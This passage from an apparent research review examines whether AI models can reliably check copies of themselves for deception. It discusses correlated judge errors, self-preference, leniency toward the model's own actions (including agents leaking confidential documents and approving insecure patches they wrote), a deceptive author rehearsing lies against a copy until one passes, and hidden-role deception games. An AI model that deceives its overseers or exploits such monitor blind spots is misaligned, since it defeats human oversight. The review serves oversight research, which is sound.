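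Song and colleagues had found almost no gap on trivia. The results probably differ because Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the answers to be judged. A model that misremembers a score as 98–91 will probably also accept 98–91 when it sees it, because both responses come from the same faulty memory. A wrong score from another source is less likely to match that memory. How well a model checks facts in general is therefore a poor guide to how well it checks its own answers.

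Some false facts are particularly hard for models to reject. When Davidson and colleagues trained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models started giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on the weekly American song charts. These models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same position a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten. Asking for more reasoning didn't improve their overall accuracy at checking. These errors weren't deceptions, but they suggest that a copy of a deceptive model may be more likely to accept an outdated fact than an invented one.

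### When two checkers miss the same thing

A second checker helps only if it catches wrong answers that the first one missed. If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. More generally, if both checkers have a miss rate of m and their misses have a correlation of r, the share of wrong answers that both miss is m² + r·m(1 − m).

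| Correlation between misses | Wrong answers that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement to be expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

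CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time. They would both be wrong 9% of the time and choose the same wrong option in a third of those cases, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and a score of one means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so a slight disagreement isn't treated as complete disagreement.

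Goel and colleagues first had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It rated only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

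Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. They did not establish what caused the correlation, but it suggests that a developer who checks a model with another company's model, instead of a copy of the same one, may gain less independence than they expect.

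A newer study found the same problem in recent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open models. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model. Across the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs of Gemini models did.

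Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. When a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it, which counts as a shared mistake. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 5% of the questions, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference to the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels would hardly matter. The 0.56 correlation is therefore best read as an upper estimate. Wrong labels could also explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

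### How much a panel is worth

Correlated errors limit what a large panel can achieve. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r contains about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

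Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. The reference answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, who were sometimes badly divided, so some of the panel's "errors" were debatable. But this disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's poor performance.

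*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an average can understate how useful a judge is. Suppose a new judge agrees with the rest on nearly every question but is usually right on the few where the panel splits five to four. It adds little to the effective number of votes, but its vote can change the result on those close questions. Developers who can identify such questions in advance could use the extra judge only on those.

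### Better ways to combine weak checkers

Panels can still work well when their members differ in quality and the method accounts for those differences. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and used 33 imperfect checkers to pick one answer. Some checkers were general models asked for a verdict, and others were reward models. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

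| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| All 33 checkers, weighted by estimated accuracy | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

Having the model check its own answers was no better than taking the first one. (The paper calls the remaining 4.2 points between the weighted panel and a perfect checker the "generation-verification gap". In that sense a small gap is good, whereas for Song and colleagues a large one is.)

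The weighted method, called Weaver, needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. It estimates each checker's accuracy largely from how often the checkers agree. If two checkers make independent errors but agree much more often than chance, both are probably fairly accurate. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate checkers and drops the worst.

Kohli also weighted judges by accuracy, but this recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost because its judges were not independent. The result probably differs from that of Saad-Falcon and colleagues because Kohli's judges varied less in accuracy. All nine were about equally accurate, so changing their weights had little effect, whereas the checkers in the other study had success rates up to 37.5 points apart.

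Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes the checkers make independent errors. If many of them share a blind spot, the method can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give them more weight. Weaver still worked on ordinary mistakes, but a deceptive author could choose a falsehood that these checkers would miss.

Adding some weaker judges can restore a little independence, but this is useful only if the panel remains accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The small models' errors had little in common with those of the large ones, but the small models also made many more of them. The mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested on one dataset, while on the other the three leading models from different companies did better without the small models.

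A second opinion takes the least compute when it uses only the probability another model assigns to an answer's wording, without asking that model for a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested this method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. On a broad multiple-choice test, low probability identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The method was particularly useful when the answering model was confident but wrong. A second model of the same size from a different family often worked as well as a much larger one. But when Qwen-7B read trivia answers by Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, the AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to both models lacking the same knowledge. All the models in the study were small, so the exact figures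 may not apply to current ones.

### From mistakes to deceptions

When the flaws are mistakes rather than deceptions, the evidence suggests that models can often judge answers better than they produce them, especially when there is a quick way to check. But a copy of the model that wrote the answer is usually the least useful checker. The studies are weaker evidence on whether rewarding checkers for finding flaws would fix this, because most of the checkers weren't trained specifically to find them.

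The poor results for self-checking may understate how well a model can catch deception by a copy of itself. When a model corrects the mistakes it recognises, only those it can't recognise remain, and a copy is unlikely to find them. But a deceptive model doesn't correct its deliberate errors. In the earlier example, a model could recognise 20 of its 40 wrong answers and corrected those before finishing. A deceptive model might submit one of those 20 on purpose, and a copy could then recognise it.

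But a deceptive author can screen its own lies and keep only those it expects to pass. Suppose a copy of the model, acting as checker, would pass 20% of the author's false drafts. If the author writes ten independent drafts and judges each as the copy would, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes. A low miss rate on randomly chosen lies would therefore give little protection against an author that can test its lies before submitting one.

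This makes shared errors more important for deception than for mistakes. Suppose another checker also passes 20% of the drafts. If its errors are independent of the author's, a draft that passed the rehearsal has a 20% chance of getting past it. If the correlation is 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models, the chance is about 65%. If the checker is a copy that always gives the same verdict as the author, the chance is 100%. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to use a different model as the checker if they are worried about deception than if they are worried only about mistakes. How much protection this gives is uncertain, because the 0.56 figure comes from ordinary errors, and the correlation may be higher or lower when an author deliberately searches for blind spots.

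## Whether a model is lenient towards its own work

A copy of a model may miss a flaw because it lacks the knowledge to see it or because it judges its own work too kindly. Researchers have measured three effects of the second kind. Their names sound alike, so the table lists the comparison used to measure each.

| Effect | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Self-preference | A judge's verdicts on its own outputs and on equally good outputs by other models |
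| Self-attribution bias | A model's ratings of one output, shown either as its own earlier reply or as text from a user |
| Self-correction blind spot | How often a model corrects one error, placed either in its own reply or in a user's message |

Self-attribution bias and the blind spot depend on where the output appears in the conversation, which a developer can change by having the model review the output in a fresh context. Self-preference would be harder to remove, because a copy of the model in a fresh context still reads text that it could have written.

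### Recognising a text or finding it familiar

Most work on self-preference starts from a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. When models such as GPT-4 compared summaries of news articles, they favoured their own. The models could also somewhat distinguish their own text from text by people or other models, and further training made them very good at it, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Models that recognised their own work better also favoured it more, which suggests that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

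Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation in the same year. They found that judges prefer text with low *perplexity*, meaning text whose words the judge model rates as likely. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it writes by picking words to which it assigns high probability. If this explanation is right, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it, and should also favour text from other models that write similarly. That would fit judges' known preference for models from their own family, for which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies.

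### Separating bias from quality

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The order of the answers can sway a judge, so each judge saw every pair in both orders.

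Much of the self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another on 100 problems, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The judge's own answer is right on 95 problems, and it prefers its own answer on all of them. On the other five, it prefers its own wrong answer four times. It has then chosen its own answer 99 times and been right in 95 of those cases, or 96%, but it has also preferred its wrong answer on four of the five problems it got wrong. Those five problems are the ones that matter for self-checking. Larger models made fewer mistakes but tended to favour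 their own wrong answers more.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much less bias in a larger model. They used open-ended questions and judged the quality of answers by the majority verdict of three other models. By that standard, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model overrated its own answers by 21.6 percentage points, and the 70-billion-parameter version by only 0.4. This result is compatible with the 86% figure, because it averages over all of a model's answers, while the 86% covers only the ones it got wrong, so a large model can have almost no bias on average and still favour its few wrong answers.

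They also had another model rewrite both sides' answers in a uniform style. In one pairing, this cut the smaller Llama model's bias from 18.7 points to 7.2. Some of the preference was therefore for a writing style, as the familiarity explanation predicts, although rewriting would also make a text harder to recognise.

### Bias or plain uncertainty

The 86% may have another cause. A model that got a question wrong probably doesn't understand it well, so it might prefer a wrong answer to a right one even when it didn't write the wrong one.

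Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own answers in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using a control that earlier studies lacked. Where a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and compared how often the judge chose the worse answer in each case. Only the extra errors the judge made when the worse answer was its own count as self-preference.

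On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. So about 19 points come from self-preference and the rest from poor judgment. Across reruns of four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total, controlling for poor judgment in this way accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported.

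The effect reversed when the reruns used the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49% of the time, but other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges its own summaries too harshly, because it rests on only 59 summaries and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior. It does show that something besides a bias towards its own work must help explain the original result.

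Some self-preference remained after the control, mainly in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B still showed 23 points of self-preference on the general-knowledge test. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and some individual results are based on a few dozen questions.

A wrong answer that the judge accepts is equally harmful to a developer whether the cause is bias or ignorance, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge mostly fails because it doesn't know the answer, hiding the author's identity will do little, and the developer needs a judge that knows more or makes different mistakes. More reasoning isn't a dependable fix either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own mistakes less when they reasoned at length first, but with the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes made the Qwen models worse.

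*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a way that removed differences in writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were given the same list of 200 prewritten sentences describing characters, settings and events. Each model repeatedly picked the 20 it thought would make the best story, and all ten then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. A simple statistical method could still identify the right model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

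Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. But some models made selections that nearly every judge rated highly, and some judges were stricter than others. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that strong self-preference isn't inevitable in current models. Judging story ideas is a matter of taste, though, so the experiment can't show whether these models would catch their own errors.

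### Whether models know their own writing

Judges might favour their own text because they recognise it, but the evidence that they can recognise it is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Bai and colleagues in which ten models rarely identified their own text better than chance.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger but less direct test. Fifteen models each wrote 1,000 short texts. Each model then judged whether a person or a machine had written each of these 15,000 texts and 1,000 human ones. If a model can recognise its own style, it should be most accurate on its own texts. Four models were significantly more accurate on their own texts than on those by other models of the same generation, three were significantly less accurate, and eight showed no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.7 was less than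 one percentage point more accurate on its own texts, while DeepSeek-V3 was about eight points less accurate on its own.

The models showed no general advantage in detecting their own text, but they had to say whether a machine wrote it, not whether they wrote it themselves. A model might recognise its own style and still mistake it for a human's.

Models may also react to their own text without being able to identify it when asked. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how certain models were about the next word as they read different texts. Each of five models was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's replies to the same questions. In further tests, the effect was strongest when the text appeared in the model's own turn of a conversation. It was almost absent in models with around 2 billion parameters, largest in those with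 around 70 billion, and barely present in a base model that had not been trained as an assistant.

Their experiment involved no ratings, so it doesn't show that this reaction makes a judge more lenient. If it does, that would help explain why the leniency Khullar and colleagues found depends so much on whether the model really wrote the output.

### Rating an action after taking it

To avoid comparing outputs of different quality, Khullar and colleagues had a model rate the same output more than once, in the reply that produced it, in a later turn or in a fresh context. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All ten showed self-attribution bias on some tasks but not all.

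In the test of code correctness, models wrote patches for real problems in open-source software and rated them from 0 to 10. Each project's own tests showed which patches worked. The AUROC fell from 0.99 when models rated patches in a fresh context to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. A failing patch therefore got a better rating than a working one in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context and about 11% in the same reply. The bias raised ratings of failing patches, which a checker most needs to catch, more than ratings of working ones.

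Khullar and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to sabotage. They added code comments, seemingly from a project maintainer, that asked for something insecure, such as a database query that an attacker could tamper with. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it whether to approve each one. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work as when it appeared in a fresh context.

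The largest changes came from scenarios in which an agent handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Models also sometimes judged their own actions much more harshly, but this was five to ten times less common.

When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about the risk of a patch, the bias did not consistently shrink, so hasty answers don't seem to be the cause. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may, as a side effect, make them stand by what they have just done.

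### Telling a model that it is the author

Merely telling a model who wrote an insecure patch had little effect on its rating. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or did not name an author. A model's average ratings in the three cases usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale.

Chae and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their story selections. They labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own, and it made no difference who had really chosen it. All ten judges tended to favour work labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for that work, GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for work labelled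 as another model's, and six others by doing both.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Labels may also matter more for judgments with no right answer, such as how original a list of story elements is, than for ones a reader can check, such as whether code contains an insecure query. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered the scores for feasibility, so the label doesn't make a judge more lenient on every measure.

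Developers lose nothing by leaving authorship out of the reviewer's instructions, so they have little reason to include it. A deceptive author might still tell the reviewer that the same model wrote the patch, for instance in a code comment. The results for insecure code suggest that this would help it little.

### Why tests on saved examples miss the bias

Developers usually test a checker on a saved set of outputs, because they can label the outputs once and reuse them. Researchers call a test *off-policy* if it uses a fixed set of outputs from elsewhere, and *on-policy* if it uses outputs the tested model has just produced.

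In an off-policy test of self-review, the experimenter pastes a saved patch into the conversation as if the model had written it. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches this way, and the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats where GPT-5 had scored 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches. That comparison changes the rater as well as whether the rater wrote the patches. But across many pairs of models, the researchers found that inflated ratings were concentrated where a model rated its own patches. This suggests that the format alone often isn't enough to inflate ratings, and that the model must also have written the output. Presumably the model somehow detects whether it did, as the models in G. and Lindsey's experiment did.

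This can badly mislead a developer. Suppose a coding agent rates its own patches and the system blocks any patch rated below 6. On the saved examples, bad patches average 3, so the system blocks nearly all of them. If the agent rates its own bad patches three points higher in real use, they average 6, and about half get through. Repeating the test on the saved examples would not reveal the problem.

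Off-policy tests, which use saved examples the model didn't produce, sometimes detect leniency towards its own work. In 200 saved scenarios involving scam emails, fake virus warnings and similar deceptions, models rated risky actions as safer when the conversation presented those actions as their own, even though they hadn't produced them. But when a test on saved examples finds no leniency, that is poor evidence that a model can review its own work in the same conversation.

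### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's text

Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, whereas Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model would correct an error unprompted. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the answer given is 3. A model will usually point out the mistake if that answer is in a user's message, but if Tsui inserts it at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue, the model often stops without correcting it.

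Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The table shows how often their final answer was right, depending on where the error was. The middle column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in the model's own reply.

| Task | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in a user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
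| School arithmetic problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics problems | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own reply) / (success with the error in a user's message)

For the school problems this is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79%. The average over models and tasks was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models were plainly capable of correcting most of these errors but didn't.

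Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. Conversations used to train ordinary assistants consist mostly of polished answers, and in five common collections at least half of the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. The typical example contained 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Tsui also changed the model's internal activity directly, so that it processed an error in its own reply more like an error in a user's message. On the school problems, this raised the model's success rate from 2% to as much as 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in a user's message.

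Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the blind spot is probably a minor problem in today's leading models. But more reasoning didn't reliably remove self-attribution bias. This may be because reasoning models learn to reconsider an answer while working on it, which doesn't help when they grade it afterwards.

The 64.5% is for errors that Tsui planted, rather than errors the models had made themselves, so that both conditions contained exactly the same error. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. Even when the errors appeared to be someone else's, the models corrected only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, probably because they couldn't produce the right answer in either case.

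### Reviewing in a separate session

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports that Kleene, a company's review tool, starts its reviewing agents without the history of the conversation that produced the code. The process paddo described does the same.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the two columns before it, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or almost nothing.

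| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, output only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, output and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, which mostly added false complaints. But it was not significantly better than a single review in the same session. Song had first reported a significant difference between those two, then left out one run whose records couldn't be verified.

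The comparison has other weaknesses. The fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the others wrote theirs in Korean. The scoring program searched the reviews for words from a Korean answer key, so it may have given the fresh sessions too little credit. The errors were also planted, not made by the reviewer in the course of the work, so self-attribution bias may have been weaker than in real use. Song's experiment therefore gives only limited support to the advice of Khullar and colleagues, though it doesn't contradict them.

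Because Claude produced the errors as well as the reviews, the experiment is also evidence about how well a model catches flaws it planted itself. In a fresh session, a copy of the model missed almost three-quarters of them, even though the errors only had to look plausible, not get past a copy. The scoring program may have wrongly counted some catches as misses, but the scoring error would have to be very large to raise the catch rate from 27% to a reliable level.

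### What a fresh context can and cannot repair

Reviewing the output in a fresh context removes the cause of both self-attribution bias and the blind spot, because the output no longer appears as something the model has said. For GPT-5's patches, this restored a nearly perfect ability to tell working code from failing code. It takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, since the system can't reuse its earlier computation on the conversation, but the small increase is worth it when the review determines whether an action goes ahead.

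A fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Missing knowledge is the larger problem in Tsui's sample of real errors, and Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests the same. It is also why copies of a model tend to share errors. A fresh context may also leave some self-preference, though the newest evidence suggests that it is small. Rewriting the output in a neutral style may reduce this self-preference, and a judge from a different model family would not be judging its own text.

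The distinction also helps in interpreting a checker's failure to report a problem. Suppose the agent that deliberately broke the login sessions rates its patch as safe when asked in the same conversation. It may be protecting its plan, but an honest agent that had introduced the same bug by accident might also rate the patch as safe. Khullar and colleagues therefore warn that such leniency isn't strong evidence of scheming. If a copy in a fresh context finds the bug, the model can evidently detect it, and the agent gave the good rating either because of the conversation's format or because it was unwilling to report the bug. If the copy also rates the patch as safe, the format of the original conversation can't explain the copy's rating, and the developer has to consider whether the copy missed the bug or chose not to report it.

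## Whether detection keeps pace with deception as models improve

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, but the flaws in those summaries were unintended, and the trend for lies could be different. If models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception, each new model will be less reliable than the last at catching lies told by copies of itself. Researchers have looked for this trend mainly in party games with hidden roles, because the same model can play the liar in one game and the listener in the next.

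### Separate ratings for lying and listening

In Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team that removes the other players one at a time. Between attacks, the remaining players discuss who the culprits are and vote on whom to expel. The majority wins by expelling every hostile player, and the hostile team wins once the majority no longer outnumbers it. In Among Us, the hostile players are called impostors and the rest crewmates. Crewmates can also win by finishing tasks around a map, and because players move from room to room, they may witness a killing or notice that someone's account of their movements is false.

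Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had 18 models play 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. The models received the rules but no advice on how to lie. Each model earned two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for its games as an impostor and one for its games as a crewmate. An impostor with rating I has this chance of beating crewmates with an average rating of C:

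chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

Sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. After each game, a rating changes by 32 times the difference between the result (one for a win, zero for a loss) and the chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,500 has a 24% chance of beating crewmates who average 1,700, so it gains about 24 points if it wins and loses about 8 if it doesn't.

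Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better than the other models at playing impostors, but only about as good as smaller and non-reasoning models at playing crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that AI progress was improving deception more than detection.

Their ratings depend only on who won, though, and an impostor can win without fooling anybody if it kills quickly and out of sight. The ratings may also understate how much models differ in detection. A perceptive crewmate can lose because its four teammates vote badly, while an impostor depends on only one partner. Even if models differed as much in detection as in deception, their crewmate ratings would probably be closer together than their impostor ratings. Lying also seems only loosely connected to winning. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger,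 2026) found that in 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, impostors mostly gave vague, hedged answers and seldom told outright lies, and that deceiving more did not reliably help them win.

### Suspicion before and after a discussion

A better test of deception is whether it changes what listeners believe. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports on 8,718 games of Among Us played by 21 models. Before and after each discussion, the players estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. In 1,920 games, copies of one model played every role, so the crewmates heard lies from another copy of the same model.

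No model lowered its copies' suspicions in those games. On average, crewmates' suspicion of an impostor rose by 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points during the discussion, depending on the model. Impostors still won about 26% of the games, mostly by killing efficiently and surviving. In the games between different models, crewmates who detected impostors well won more often, with a correlation of 0.81. For impostors, the correlation between winning and allaying suspicion was only 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance. A rating based on impostors' wins may therefore be a poor measure of deception.

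The table shows the results when models played copies of themselves. The detection score is one minus the average squared error of the crewmates' estimates, so a perfect detector would score 1.

| Models | Detection score | Rise in suspicion of impostors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–4 billion parameters | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Open, 8 billion | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| Open, 26–70 billion | 0.83 | 9.9 |
| Closed, smaller versions | 0.83 | 8.2 |
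| Closed, largest versions | 0.84 | 9.6 |

A crewmate that knew only the number of impostors and suspected every other player equally would score about 0.80 at the start of these games. The small models were therefore hardly better than guessing, and the large ones were modestly better. Mirakhor concluded that larger models are better at detection but not at deception, the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found.

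The evidence about detection is stronger than the evidence about deception. Suspicion of an impostor may rise because another player saw it kill someone, even if its lies helped it. The game's software also rejected any statement that placed the speaker in a room it hadn't visited, so an impostor could lie about when it had been in a room but couldn't make up a visit.

Across the 21 models, the better a model was at detection, the more its impostors raised suspicion of themselves, with a correlation of 0.75. When a model plays its own copies, a good detector's impostors face good detectors, so the correlation doesn't show that skill at detecting lies makes a model worse at telling them. But Mirakhor found that larger open models were no better at deceiving in games against other models either, so tougher opponents are probably not the whole explanation.

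In those games, impostors were generally somewhat less successful at deceiving a different model than at deceiving copies of themselves. The difference was largest for the models that had done best against their copies, although chance would produce some of that pattern because unusually good results rarely repeat. The finding gives developers another reason to prefer a different model as the checker, and unlike the studies of shared mistakes, it comes from models that were trying to mislead.

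### Catching individual statements

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) examined single statements instead of whole games. In 100 games of Werewolf, each speaker privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive, and the other players judged the statement without seeing that record.

The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the werewolves deceived. The abstract says 31% of turns, but the results list 56 deceptive statements out of 74, or 76%. By the counts in the paper, listeners flagged 57% of all deceptive statements, missing 43%, and wrongly flagged 44% of honest ones. The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

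The labels make these figures hard to interpret. Villagers, who are on the honest side, described 71% of their own statements as deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves did. They seem to have counted hedging and withholding information as deception. So a listener who rightly trusted a villager would often count as having missed a deception.

Even with perfect labels, a skilled listener could score low. Suppose an impostor kills someone and later says it was alone in the storage room, while an innocent crewmate says it was alone in the engine room. If nobody saw either of them, no listener, however capable, can tell which statement is false. The impostor knows only because it was there. A fair measure of skill would compare the listener with an ideal reasoner that had the same evidence.

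Games also differ from real oversight in that the rules permit lying and everyone knows that somebody is doing it. Players are therefore more suspicious than they might be when reviewing a routine code change. Because lying is part of the task, a model's willingness to bluff is weak evidence that it would deceive its developers.

### Giving every listener the same lies

When models play against each other, one may seem better at detecting lies only because its opponents were worse at lying. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, avoided this problem by having 40 open models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, read the same recorded games of Werewolf. Each model took the position of a villager. It rated two players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), read a message in which one accused the other, and reported how its opinion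 of each had changed. The test used 1,224 such messages.

Before reading the accusations, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated werewolves 0.8 points higher than villagers, and models above 10 billion rated them about 1.3 points higher. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the werewolves from the course of the game, though most of the improvement came before 10 billion parameters.

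Larger models were no better at noticing when a player they trusted was lying. When a trusted player accused another, models with at least 30 billion parameters raised their suspicion of the accused by 0.96 points if the accuser was a villager and by 1.00 if the accuser was secretly a werewolf. When they already distrusted a werewolf, however, its accusation lowered their suspicion of the accused by 0.12 points and raised their suspicion of the werewolf by 0.47. The smallest models believed even distrusted werewolves to some extent, and trusted them more after the accusation.

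Larger models were thus better at acting on suspicions they already had, but not at recognising a lie from the accusation itself. Some of the lies may have contained no sign that they were false. The result still suggests a risk for self-checking, because a copy that starts out trusting the author could be misled in the same way. Yang and colleagues didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT, which might do better.

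### Current models and an unwelcome warning

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a game that assigns no player the role of liar. Four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth two points to a player alone in the room and less to players who share it. A player who chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses one point. One player knows which room is the death room. That player's instructions describe this knowledge as secret but don't tell it to deceive anyone.

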